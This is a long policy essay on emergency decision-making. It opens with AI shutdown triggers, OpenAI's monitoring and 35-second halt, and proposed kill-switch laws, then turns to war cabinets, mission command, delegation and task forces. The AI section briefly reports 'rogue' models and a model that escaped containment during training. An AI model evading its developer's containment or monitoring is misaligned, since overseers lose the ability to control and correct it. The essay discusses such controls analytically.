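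The hard part of using a trigger is knowing when it has been met. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a risk level called Critical. Fortune (2026) reported that a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no human guidance. OpenAI would then "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, safety experts suggested that the behaviour of OpenAI's "rogue" models might mean the company had already reached this level.

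Outsiders could not settle the matter by measurement, as they could with a river, because somebody has to judge whether an attack was entirely new and whether the target was well defended. Under a voluntary commitment, that person works for the company that would have to stop. OpenAI did restrict its own work after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It says it immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. That is to its credit, but the pause came after an incident, and an if-then commitment is meant to take effect earlier.

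### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI described a more mechanical safeguard in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. It now trains models without an internet connection. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

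The automatic stop is a trigger that acts by itself. It suits this use well because contact with the internet is a fairly clear signal and a false alarm wastes only some computing time. The 35 seconds measure only how long the order takes to work. If monitors need an hour to notice a problem and a manager needs another hour to decide, the total delay is two hours and 35 seconds. The company also has reason to keep testing the mechanism, since an earlier one failed in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

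### Proposed emergency powers over AI

Politicians have been trying to give governments a similar power. In July 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A September draft from Senate negotiators would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

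Three more proposals followed in the autumn, none of which is law. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations on 18 November, and three members of the House of Representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the next day. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that his successor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to move quickly on legislation.

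| Proposal | Condition for stopping a model | Who would probably detect it | Who could order the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Registered evaluators, whom the labs may pay | A judge |
| California | An emergency | Companies and independent testers | The state |
| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Companies and outside reviewers | The federal government |

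The conditions for California and the SAFE AI Act come from two statements, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that both conditions require judgement rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power would have to interpret them under pressure. They authorize a decision without saying when anyone must take it. That might be tolerable, because lawmakers cannot list every way an AI model could become dangerous, and a narrow list could leave the government powerless in a case nobody foresaw, much as the influenza strategy did.

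Anthropic's draft bill looks more like a proper trigger because it contains numbers. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) sets out the damage thresholds, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. These thresholds specify how large the loss must be, but not how likely. If blocking a model cost $50 million and averted a $1 billion loss, the cost-loss rule would favour blocking it whenever the probability of that loss exceeded 5%. A judge might require a much higher probability before finding the risk "imminent".

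The draft's process would also be slow. The evaluators would examine models periodically and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The government would then have to persuade the judge. A danger that appeared just after an evaluation could go unreported until the next one, unless the company disclosed it.

Whichever proposal succeeds, companies will often be the first to know about a critical incident. Under California's existing approach, according to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, developers report these incidents themselves within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Newsom's recommendations would add independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, which could shorten the delay if the testers have continuous access.

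Detection also depends on what the testers look for. A monitor can record a model reaching a network that it should not be able to reach, and an outsider can check this, but by then a safeguard has already failed. Tests of dangerous abilities can give earlier warning, but their results are more open to dispute. Regulators could use both. A worrying test result could prompt a meeting within a day, and an escape during training could stop the run at once. An automatic shutdown is harder to justify for a model already in wide use, because hospitals and businesses may depend on it and a false alarm would do far more harm.

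## Putting a small group in charge: war cabinets

Plans like the War Book cover only the first days of a crisis, and then somebody has to settle the questions that nobody foresaw. For the first two years of the First World War, Britain's final decisions were made by a cabinet that had grown to 23 members by late 1916. It met once or twice a week, without an agenda or minutes. Lord Curzon, who joined it in 1915, told the House of Lords in June 1918 that ministers sometimes acted on what they thought was a decision, then found that their colleagues had not made one. Hansard (1918) records his defence of the new system and some sharp attacks on it.

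Size was part of the problem. In a two-hour meeting, 23 people have about five minutes each to speak, while five people have 24 minutes each.

A war cabinet is a small group of senior ministers with authority to direct a war or emergency for the whole government. David Lloyd George became prime minister on 7 December 1916 and held the first meeting of his five-member War Cabinet two days later. The other members were Curzon, Andrew Bonar Law, Lord Milner and Arthur Henderson. *9 December 1916* (2016), a post on the British government's history blog, points out that only Bonar Law, the chancellor of the exchequer, ran a department. The Spectator (1916) explained Lloyd George's principle that nobody could run a department well and also help direct the whole war. He therefore left out even the ministers for the army, the navy and munitions.

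Britain had already tried a committee of the departmental ministers most concerned with the war. The War Cabinet judged in its report on its work in 1917 that this had not been enough, according to extracts in The Hongkong Daily Press' *Britain's War Effort* (1918).

### From agenda to printed minutes

Maurice Hankey, a former Royal Marines officer, ran the new secretariat. The National Archives' *Sir Maurice Hankey and the birth of modern government* credits him with drawing up the War Cabinet's rules of procedure. He had ten assistants, and the whole office cost about £14,000 a year, according to Hansard (1917).

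Any minister could ask for a subject to go on the agenda. The secretariat obtained the papers and gave each subject a time. If two ministers could not settle a disagreement beforehand, each circulated a written case.

The War Cabinet usually met at half past eleven or noon. The service chiefs reported on the previous day's fighting, and the foreign secretary on diplomacy. Then the ministers concerned with the first item, who had been telephoned a few minutes earlier, came in with their experts. They argued the case, heard the discussion and the decision, and made way for the next group. Curzon said that ten to twenty people might be in the room, and sometimes thirty. The meetings were therefore often no smaller than before, but fewer people had to agree.

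The secretaries typed up the proceedings the same evening for those present to correct, and printed them a day or two later. They also sent each decision to the departments that had to carry it out. A separate secretariat serving the prime minister was partly responsible for checking that departments had done so, according to Naylor's *The Establishment of the Cabinet Secretariat* (1971).

The War Cabinet delegated many questions. It might ask one member to settle a dispute, and he could hear the ministers involved that afternoon and decide before nightfall. For harder subjects, such as shipping or army pay, it set up 92 temporary committees in eighteen months. A few subjects came up so often that their committees became permanent. Jan Smuts, a South African general who joined the War Cabinet in 1917, at first decided alone which departments got scarce labour and materials. This work grew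 into the War Priorities Committee. The chairman of a permanent committee could decide on the cabinet's behalf or refer a large question upward. Hankey's assistants served as the committees' secretaries, and members of the War Cabinet received the proceedings.

### The new bottleneck

The old cabinet and its War Committee met a total of 59 times in the 146 days before the change, while the War Cabinet and related bodies met 146 times in the next 146 days. The report for 1917 recorded more than 300 meetings that year, as the Nelson Evening Mail's *The War* (1918) noted, and more than 200 outsiders who had attended. By June 1918 Curzon put the number at 381.

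These figures show how hard the members worked, but also how much of the government's business now depended on half a dozen people. One agenda from early 1917, in The National Archives' catalogue, has sixteen items. It begins with the Western Front and Mesopotamia and goes on to scrap metal, a proposed war museum and motor cars for ministers. Viscount Midleton, who opened the Lords debate, claimed that even the fastest reader in the War Cabinet needed three hours a day to read the papers.

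Curzon denied that there was any congestion. He said the weekly list of questions ready for decision had averaged thirteen over the previous three months, and that the War Cabinet usually cleared it in two or three days. Both men could have been right, because the list understated members' work by leaving out the daily war reports and the questions they were settling in committees. Curzon himself chaired the committee on the Middle East and led the government in the Lords. He had to leave the debate early for a cabinet meeting, and the next speaker called this a good illustration of the problem.

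Midleton also complained about the roof at Charterhouse, a school where he was a governor. A fire had left 80 boys without beds, and no department he approached could authorize repairs costing more than £5,000. He thought the question had to go to the War Cabinet. Curzon replied that the War Priorities Committee existed for such cases. But if a former war secretary did not know who could approve the repairs, other people were probably also sending questions to a higher level than necessary.

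The critics wanted a second cabinet for home affairs. Curzon objected that nobody could draw a line between home affairs and the war. Ships carried both troops and food. If the government cut food imports, farmers had to grow more and needed ploughs to do it. The munitions minister then had to consider whether his steel should go into ploughs, aircraft or shells.

### How much changed in 1916?

Lloyd George's War Cabinet had three predecessors. A parliamentary answer in Hansard (1917) gives the membership and the dates on which one replaced another.

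| Body | Began | Ministers | Could the full cabinet overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War Council | November 1914 | 7 | Yes |
| Dardanelles Committee | June 1915 | 11 | Yes |
| War Committee | November 1915 | 6 at a time | Yes |
| War Cabinet | December 1916 | 5, later 6 or 7 | No |

Historians disagree about how sharp the break was. Peter Hennessy wrote that Lloyd George and Hankey streamlined the system "in the space of a week", while William Philpott's *Hankey, Maurice Pascal Alers Hankey, Baron* (1914-1918-online, 2015) describes a gradual adaptation that began in 1914. A contemporary account, Fairlie's *British War Cabinets* (1918), called the changes fundamental.

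Philpott has the better case on methods. Hankey had been taking formal minutes since the War Council of 1914, and five of his ten assistants came with him from the earlier secretariat. Even Hennessy traces the methods to the pre-war Committee of Imperial Defence. The main change was in authority. Before December 1916, a small committee could debate a major change of policy and then have to persuade a cabinet of 23, a second stage that Lloyd George removed.

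It is harder to show that the war went better as a result. The Spectator (1918) thought the new system had not been proven better, because departments still quarrelled and their quarrels still went to the same few people. The system and the prime minister also changed at the same time, so nobody can separate their effects. Naylor argues that Lloyd George changed the style of administration more than the content of policy. Lloyd George could not replace the head of the army until 1918, and never dared to remove Douglas Haig, the commander in France.

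Even five or six members eventually proved too many for daily strategy. From May 1918, Lloyd George met Milner and the new head of the army apart from the full War Cabinet, in a group known as the X Committee. A century later, Boris Johnson similarly held small discussions before his formal Covid committees.

### Churchill divides the work

Neville Chamberlain began the Second World War with a War Cabinet of nine. When Winston Churchill replaced him in May 1940, he cut it to five and made himself minister of defence. He had no defence ministry to run, but used the title to deal directly with the chiefs of the army, navy and air force. A small military staff under Hastings Ismay prepared the work and passed on instructions. The three service ministers kept their departments but lost most of their say in strategy.

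A separate committee dealt with home affairs. Chamberlain, who had stayed on as lord president of the council, a senior post without a large department, began chairing it in June 1940 to coordinate the other home-front committees. John Anderson, a former civil servant, took over in October. From early 1941 the Lord President's Committee, helped by a new team of economists in the cabinet's secretariat, settled most disputes about food, labour, prices and coal without referring them to the War Cabinet.

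This came close to the home cabinet that Curzon had called impossible. It worked partly because its chairman also sat in the War Cabinet, so he knew when a domestic issue such as coal had begun to affect the war. Lloyd George's government had set up a Home Affairs Committee in 1918, but the home secretary, who chaired it, was not in the War Cabinet, and one of the critics in the Lords called this the committee's weakness.

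Churchill's arrangement sped up military decisions, but it relied heavily on the chiefs' willingness to resist him. After the fall of Tobruk in June 1942, some members of Parliament argued that he should give up one of his two jobs, but he easily won the vote of confidence. His War Cabinet also didn't stay small. It had eight members by October 1940.

### The Executive Committee of 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. He gathered about a dozen officials, a group he later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. Unlike a war cabinet, the committee could only advise Kennedy, who made the decisions.

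On the first day, Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards an air strike, and if they had had to decide that day they might well have ordered one. But they kept the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba secret for almost a week, and used the time to change their minds. Separate groups wrote out the case for a strike and the case for a blockade, then exchanged papers and criticized each other's. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak more freely. He announced a blockade on 22 October, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles on the 28th.

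The committee is therefore good evidence that a small group can improve a decision if it has time, but weak evidence of how such a group handles a heavy load. Its members spent almost two weeks on one question, while Lloyd George's colleagues faced a new list of questions every Monday for nearly two years. The committee also lacked good information, even though it deliberated well. Cuba held far more Soviet troops than the CIA had estimated, and tactical nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about. On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy and a handful of advisers agreed to promise privately that American missiles would leave Turkey, and kept this from the rest of the committee.

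### When small groups decide badly

The War Council had only seven ministers when it approved the naval attack on the Dardanelles, the strait leading to Constantinople, in January 1915. The attack failed, and so did the landings at Gallipoli that followed, in which about 44,000 Allied soldiers died. The official inquiry found in 1917 that the admirals at the table had kept their doubts to themselves because they thought it was not their place to contradict their own minister, Churchill. The other ministers took their silence for agreement without asking, and Hankey's minutes recorded no objection. Hankey had himself argued for striking at Germany through Turkey in a memorandum of December 1914, which shows how easily the person who runs the meetings can become an advocate. The War Council then did not meet between 19 March and 14 May, although the army landed on 25 April.

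The psychologist Irving Janis offered a general explanation of such failures in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). In his account, members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. They censor their own doubts, mistake silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who dissents. His best-known example is Kennedy's approval of the Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba in 1961. His counterexample was the Executive Committee, which included many of the same people, so he attributed its success to better procedures.

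Later research supports only part of this theory. Janis mostly chose famous failures and then looked for the symptoms, so his cases cannot show how often successful groups have them too. In laboratory tests, Matie Flowers (1977) and Carrie Leana (1985) found that groups considered fewer solutions when the leader pushed a preferred answer. Closeness did not have the predicted effect, and Leana's close-knit groups censored themselves less. These tests used students solving an invented problem, which is weak evidence about war cabinets, but Philip Tetlock and colleagues (1992) reached a similar result from historians' accounts of real decisions. They found that faulty procedures were associated with premature agreement, while closeness and stress did not predict it. These findings suggest that a prime minister risks more by announcing a view first than by appointing friends.

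The loss of departmental knowledge is a separate problem, which in 1916 resulted directly from the War Cabinet's design. A former minister who had appeared before the War Cabinet about three times told the Lords that the country needed decisions from people "soaked in the work of their Departments". He argued that hearing each side for a quarter of an hour was no substitute, especially on questions that kept coming back. Curzon answered, reasonably, that experts could now speak to the cabinet directly, but an expert who attends for only one item cannot warn about a mistake in the next.

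Exhaustion is harder to measure. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and a member of the Executive Committee, later wrote that the pressure had been too much for some members. The peers of 1918 worried less that ministers would collapse than that they would have no time to think.

### When a small group is worth having

A small group saves time only if its decisions are final. The War Committee of 1916 was almost as small as the War Cabinet, but it could not settle major questions by itself.

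The committees beneath a war cabinet also save it less time when their decisions are appealed. Suppose departments raise 60 disputes a week, committees settle 50, and the war cabinet can handle 20. The war cabinet receives the other ten, and the formula for a simple queue gives a mean time of a tenth of a week from arrival to decision. If eight of the 50 settled disputes come back on appeal, the load rises to 18 and the mean time to half a week. A prime minister who readily hears appeals can therefore undo most of the benefit of delegating. Sharing a member between the two bodies, as Churchill did, should reduce appeals, because the committee can then judge what the war cabinet would accept.

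Deciding quickly need not make decisions worse if experts are present and someone is required to ask for their views. In the discussions that led to the Dardanelles campaign, experts were present but nobody asked them. For decisions that are hard to reverse, having two people write opposing cases, as Kennedy's advisers did, is also worthwhile, even if it takes an extra day. A written agenda and a same-day record take little effort, so there is little reason to skip them.

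Some decisions also need the consent of more than five people. Lloyd George summoned all his ministers to discuss extending the vote and, more than once, Ireland. In May 1940, while the War Cabinet was arguing over whether to explore peace terms through Italy, Churchill asked some 25 ministers outside it whether Britain should keep fighting. He wanted their support and got it, so the consultation was hardly neutral. But it took less than an afternoon and committed the wider government to a decision all its members would have to defend.

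## Delegating by intent: mission command

Even a well-run war cabinet can settle only a few questions a day, so people further down have to make most decisions in a crisis. Waiting for instructions leaves questions queuing at the top, but if each person does what seems best locally, their decisions may not fit together. The armed forces try to avoid both problems through mission command, in which superiors set the aim and the limits and subordinates choose the method.

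### From Jena to the US Army

After Napoleon routed the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian officers spent the following decades rebuilding it and arguing about how to command large forces spread over long distances. They came to accept that an officer in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, issued only general instructions about the main objective and left tactics to his subordinates. He wrote that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and adds to his own until he can no longer do all of it.

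After wars against Denmark, Austria and France, the German army put this approach, known as *Auftragstaktik* or "mission tactics", into its regulations of 1888. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces current American doctrine back to it, and starts from the premise that no single person can keep up with the number of decisions a battle requires. It has seven principles:

- Competence: people can do their jobs, through training and experience.
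- Mutual trust: superiors and subordinates rely on each other's judgement and support.
- Shared understanding: they see the situation and the purpose in much the same way.
- Commander's intent: a short statement gives the operation's purpose and the desired end state.
- Mission orders: orders set out the results to achieve, not how to achieve them.
- Disciplined initiative: subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits, then act to achieve the intent.
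- Risk acceptance: commanders weigh risks and accept some, because waiting for perfect information is also risky.

The commander should write the intent personally, in no more than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Subordinates are obliged, not just permitted, to use their initiative. If there is time, they should tell the commander what has changed and what they propose. If they are unsure whether to ask first or seize a passing opportunity, they should act, as long as the action fits the intent.

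Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of 4 April 1864, during the American Civil War, is an early example of mission command. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and do as much damage as he could to the enemy's resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied six days later with a plan and a restatement of the aim. He added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against other Union forces, something Grant's instructions to him had not spelled out. The reply let Grant check that Sherman had understood before either of them moved.

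### What the order contains

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control*, issued in 1996, contrasts mission command with detailed command, in which the superior directs the method as well. In outline, the two kinds of order differ like this:

| | Detailed command | Mission command |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Often left implicit in the instructions | Stated, with the reasons |
| Method | Specific steps and timings | Left to the subordinate |
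| Coordination | The superior arranges it | Subordinates arrange most of it among themselves |
| If the situation changes | Report, then wait for new orders | Adapt within the intent, and report |

Most orders mix the two. An air assault needs a strict timetable while the helicopters are flying and landing, but much less detail about the fighting on the ground.

The same contrast applies to civilian work. Suppose a storm cuts the power to a region with nine hospitals. Under detailed command, the energy ministry would tell its regional official which generator to send to which hospital, and by when. Under mission command, it might send her this statement instead:

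- Purpose: keep patients safe until engineers have repaired the grid.
- End state: by 6 p.m. tomorrow, every hospital has mains power or a working generator with 48 hours of fuel. Intensive care and dialysis come first.
- Limits: spend no more than £3 million. Take equipment from any government site except waterworks and emergency call centres. Do not skip the safety checks when reconnecting a building.
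- Refer upward: evacuating a hospital, cutting off homes to supply one, taking private generators without consent, or any sign that you will miss the deadline.

At two in the morning, one hospital's generator fails. The official knows that another hospital got its mains power back at midnight, so she moves its generator to the first. Under the detailed order, she would have had to wake somebody at the ministry who knew less than she did. An instruction to "restore power as soon as possible" would also have been short, but it would not have told her which patients came first or how much she could spend.

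### Why delegation adds bandwidth, and what it needs

If 60 decisions a week reach a minister who can settle 50, the queue grows without limit. Suppose six regional officials take ten each instead. Each official is much slower than the minister and can settle only 15 a week, but by the formula for a simple queue, the mean time to an answer is 1/(15 − 10), or a fifth of a week. If each official refers one decision in ten upward, the minister receives six a week and usually answers them within hours.

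Delegation also speeds up decisions. In a centralized system, a report has to travel up and an order has to travel down, and every layer adds delay and some distortion. The person on the spot can act without either, and often knows more about the situation than their superiors do.

These gains disappear if the officials decide badly, because leaders then have to make new decisions to fix the mistakes. Officials also need to know what their counterparts are doing. In spring 2020, American states bid against one another for ventilators and masks. Each purchase made sense for the state that made it, but together the purchases helped drive up prices.

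Tolerating honest error may be the hardest condition for a government to meet. In its 1941 field manual, the US Army told soldiers that neglecting an opportunity deserved more censure than an error of judgement. Civil servants often face the opposite incentive. When researchers asked procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, what would harm their careers, far more named incomplete paperwork than overpaying as a severe obstacle. A minister who wants initiative has to defend people whose reasonable decisions turn out badly. That takes some courage, because the minister remains answerable for the decisions they delegate.

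### The economics of handing over a decision

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A minister who signs whatever officials recommend has only formal authority.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into finding a good option. Whoever has formal authority picks their own option if they have found one, and otherwise accepts the other's proposal. If neither has found one, nothing happens. A subordinate who expects the superior to overrule them has less reason to look for a good option.

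For example, suppose that the best option is worth 100 to a minister and an official's favourite is worth 80 to the minister on average. The minister finds the best option in half of all cases. The official finds a favourite in 40% of cases if the minister can overrule it, and in 60% if not. The value to the minister of keeping authority is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 80 = 66,

and the value of delegating is

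0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 68.

If the minister could find the best option in 90% of cases, keeping authority would be worth at least 90. Delegating would be worth 84, assuming the official still succeeded in 60% of cases. A crisis tends to move ministers from the second situation towards the first. Accounting for waiting time, which the model leaves out, would strengthen the case for delegating, because a minister too busy to look into a question ends up approving the recommendation after a delay.

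The alternative to delegating is to ask the official for advice and keep the decision. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) compares the two, starting from the premise that experts whose aims differ slightly from their superior's will slant their advice.

Suppose a region needs between 0 and 100 generators, with every number equally likely. Only the official knows the number, and he always wants to send ten more than the minister would. If the minister delegates the decision, the region gets ten too many. If the minister asks for a figure instead, the official has a reason to exaggerate, so the minister discounts the answer, which gives the official a reason to exaggerate further. The official can credibly convey only whether the need is above or below 30. The minister then sends 65 generators if it is above and 15 if it is below. The typical error, giving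 extra weight to large misses, is about 18 generators, compared with 10 under delegation.

In this example, delegation is the better choice until the official's bias reaches about 29. Advice becomes worthless at 25, so delegating beats asking whenever advice is of any use. This result depends on the official knowing much more than the minister, and on the minister being unable to check what the official says. A minister who can inspect the hospitals, or who has dealt with the official for years, can get more out of advice. The minister can also delegate with a ceiling, which would prevent the most excessive orders. This is one reason intent statements include limits.

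### Tests of autonomy in government and business

The strongest evidence comes from *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021), a randomized experiment with about 600 procurement officers in Punjab. The officers buy supplies such as paper and cleaning products for government offices. Before they can pay a supplier, a separate office, the Accountant General's, must approve the paperwork and can delay payment by demanding more documents.

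The researchers gave one group of officers more autonomy. Each received about $1,000 in cash to spend without prior approval, and the government fixed the list of documents that monitors could demand for other purchases. A second group could earn bonuses for good value, a third had both, and a fourth had neither. The team compared what the four groups paid for 25 standard goods, using records of some 21,000 purchases over two years.

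Officers with more autonomy paid about 9% less for equivalent goods. Bonuses alone cut prices by about 3%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Autonomy made no difference where the monitors approved purchases promptly through the year, but it cut prices by up to 20% where they left many approvals until the last month. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it deserves less confidence than the average effect. But it fits their model, in which adding a monitor with a veto lowers prices only if the monitor serves the public better than the officer does.

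Autonomy did not make extremely high prices more common, which gives some reassurance about corruption. The cash spending remained subject to audit after the end of the year. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary for policymakers, recommends combining greater freedom with rigorous later audit, but warns that autonomy might attract dishonest officers over time. Buying stationery in ordinary times is very different from managing an emergency. Still, the experiment bears directly on rules like the one requiring Kristi Noem's approval for FEMA's contracts, because it shows that a check before payment can cost more than it saves.

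Studies of whole organizations point the same way. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) used engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects run by 63 organizations in Nigeria. It could compare similar projects under different managers because several organizations often did the same kind of work (18 built boreholes). In an earlier version of the paper, a one-standard-deviation increase in staff autonomy went with an 18% higher completion rate, while more monitoring and stronger incentives went with lower completion. *Management and bureaucratic effectiveness* (Rasul, Rogger and Williams, 2017) found the same pattern in 3,628 projects in Ghana, using the organizations' own progress reports.

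These are correlations. Good staff may both finish more projects and earn more freedom, and managers may monitor more closely when projects are already in trouble. The Ghanaian study makes a chance result less likely, but it is also correlational.

Neither country's data shows whether autonomy matters more when events are hard to predict, which is the important question for a crisis. Dan Honig studied this in *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), using ratings of more than 14,000 aid projects from nine agencies and eight case studies. Projects generally did worse in more fragile countries, but the decline was smaller for agencies that gave their field staff more freedom. Control from headquarters worked comparatively well when results were easy to measure, as in road building. But many of the ratings came from the agencies themselves, and the nine agencies differ in many ways besides autonomy.

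*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (2021), by Aghion, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that in the industries hit hardest by the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, firms that had already given more power to plant managers did better than centralized ones. It covers manufacturers in ten wealthy countries and a separate set of American plants. The opposite result was plausible, since head offices may find it easier to close plants and cut jobs. The paper uses measures of delegation from before the crisis, so the result does not come from firms restructuring in response to it. The comparison with government is imperfect, because factories can often adapt separately, while ministries in an emergency are more likely to get in each other's way.

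These studies make a fairly good case for delegating routine and local decisions, and suggest that the case gets stronger in turbulent conditions. None of them tested whether officials should decide something like a national lockdown.

### What the military critics get right

One complaint about mission command is that armies preach it and then centralize. Lythgoe, a serving US Army officer, wrote in *Beyond Auftragstaktik* (2020) that many commanders control too much because they distrust their subordinates, avoid risk or dislike uncertainty. Peacetime routine makes this worse. A 2019 article by senior officers, quoted in the Army War College's online journal War Room, described how garrison bureaucracy often conflicts with the doctrine. In 2002 Leonard Wong, a researcher at the college, found that the army required 297 days of training a year from company commanders who had 256 days available.

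This criticism applies well to armies but only weakly to the idea of mission command. The 2019 doctrine calls for commanders to practise delegation in training and everyday work, because people don't learn to use initiative on the first day of a war. The same is true of ministries, where officials who normally need permission to order a printer will probably not move a generator on their own authority in a crisis.

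Lythgoe mainly criticizes the opposite error, delegating as much as possible in all circumstances. In the 1956 Suez war, Israeli brigades fought almost independently, with little more than a mission and their commander's intent. They failed to support one another and often fired on their own side. By the Six-Day War of 1967, Israel had strengthened coordination from above, and its army did far better. The comparison is at most weak evidence for tighter coordination, because Israel also destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the first morning of the 1967 war.

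Two Israeli divisions in that war offer a more useful comparison. Israel Tal's division improvised its way along the Sinai coast after its intelligence proved wrong, while Ariel Sharon's made a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position. Both succeeded, which suggests that the right amount of control depends on the task, even within a single campaign.

Lythgoe also points out that a statement of intent goes out of date. At Sedan in May 1940, the German general Friedrich Kirchner pushed on beyond the river Meuse without orders, as his superior Heinz Guderian would have wished. But the divisions on either side of him had made little progress, which left his troops exposed. Guderian hurried tanks across just in time to meet a French counterattack. Kirchner's initiative succeeded because the Germans had rehearsed the crossing and Guderian quickly adjusted the plan to fit his advance.

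Lythgoe therefore wants commanders to coordinate, issue their intent, let subordinates act, hear their reports and then repeat the cycle. The U.S. Army already expects commanders to keep reassessing how much control they need, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In the hospital example, the ministry might reissue its statement every morning and hold a short call among neighbouring regions, so that two officials do not send for the same generator.

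### Which decisions to keep at the top

Army doctrine has commanders identify the decisions that only they can make, and leaves the choice to them. Governments need a similar class of reserved decisions. Three questions can help to pick them out:

- Reversibility: could somebody undo the decision within days at a modest cost?
- Spillover: would the effects stay mostly within the official's own area?
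- Legitimacy: would the people who bear the cost accept that this official had the right to decide?

If the answer to all three is yes, the official should decide and report afterwards. If any answer is clearly no, the decision is reserved. In doubtful cases, the official can tell her superior what she intends to do and go ahead at a stated time unless the superior objects. The US Army encourages this too. The superior spends a few minutes reading and has to make a full decision only when something looks wrong.

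| Decision after the storm | Reversible? | Local? | Legitimate for an official? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a state-owned generator between two hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | The official |
| Borrow generators from the next region for two days | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | The official, after giving notice |
| Evacuate a hospital | No | No, other hospitals fill up | Doubtful | The minister |
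| Cut off homes to supply a hospital | Mostly | No | No | The minister |

The test needs an exception for extreme urgency. If a hospital is on fire, its manager should evacuate it without waiting for approval, even though the decision is hard to reverse. Where delay would probably do more harm than a mistake, ministers should authorize the action in advance and state the conditions for taking it. Every other reserved decision needs a named stand-in, because otherwise it can be delayed when one person is ill or on a plane.

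Cost is a poor substitute for these questions. Noem's $100,000 threshold sent the extension of a disaster call-centre contract to the secretary, although the decision was uncontroversial and fairly easy to reverse. An order to stay indoors may cost almost nothing to issue, yet it affects millions of people and clearly belongs with ministers.

The list also has to stay short. If 80 decisions arrive each week and 5% are reserved, the minister has four to make. If nervous officials expand the list to cover half of them, she has 40, and the old queue returns. One way to trim the list is to find the questions she keeps answering the same way, since she can probably turn those answers into a rule for somebody else to apply.

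## Setting up an emergency task force

Delegation works best when officials can make their decisions separately. Some emergencies instead require one large job that no existing official has the authority to do. Getting a new vaccine to the public, for example, involves paying for trials, expanding factories, satisfying the regulator and arranging delivery, tasks that belong to different departments in most governments. A task force is a temporary body with one goal, its own leader and people drawn from several organizations.

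An emergency task force saves time mainly by shortening the chain of approvals. If five offices each take two weeks to consider a contract, one after another, the contract takes ten weeks. If each office sends someone with the authority to decide on its behalf, the five can consider the contract together and finish in about two weeks.

### Six choices

Whoever sets up a task force has to settle six things:

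1. A measurable goal. Staff who are working towards 300 million doses can turn down requests that do not help. But people tend to neglect whatever the number leaves out, as happened with Hancock's target for Covid tests.
2. An accountable leader. One person answers for the result, and can quickly reach the head of government when a department refuses to cooperate.
3. Money committed in advance. A company will rarely expand a factory if its funding depends on a later vote.
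4. Contracting authority. Without it, the task force's deals join the same queue as everybody else's.
5. A route past normal clearance. Regulators, lawyers and finance officials see proposals early and together, and drop the steps that matter least in an emergency.
6. An end date. Departments lend good people more readily for six months than for good, and somebody has to justify keeping the special powers after that.

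The fourth and fifth choices carry most of the risk because they remove checks. An early end date can also make the promise of money less credible, because a supplier with a three-year contract wants to know who will pay in the third year.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, the goal was to produce 300 million doses of safe and effective Covid vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The health and defence departments ran the operation together. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, led the scientific side, and Gustave Perna, a four-star general, handled logistics. The operation had two leaders, but their jobs overlapped little.

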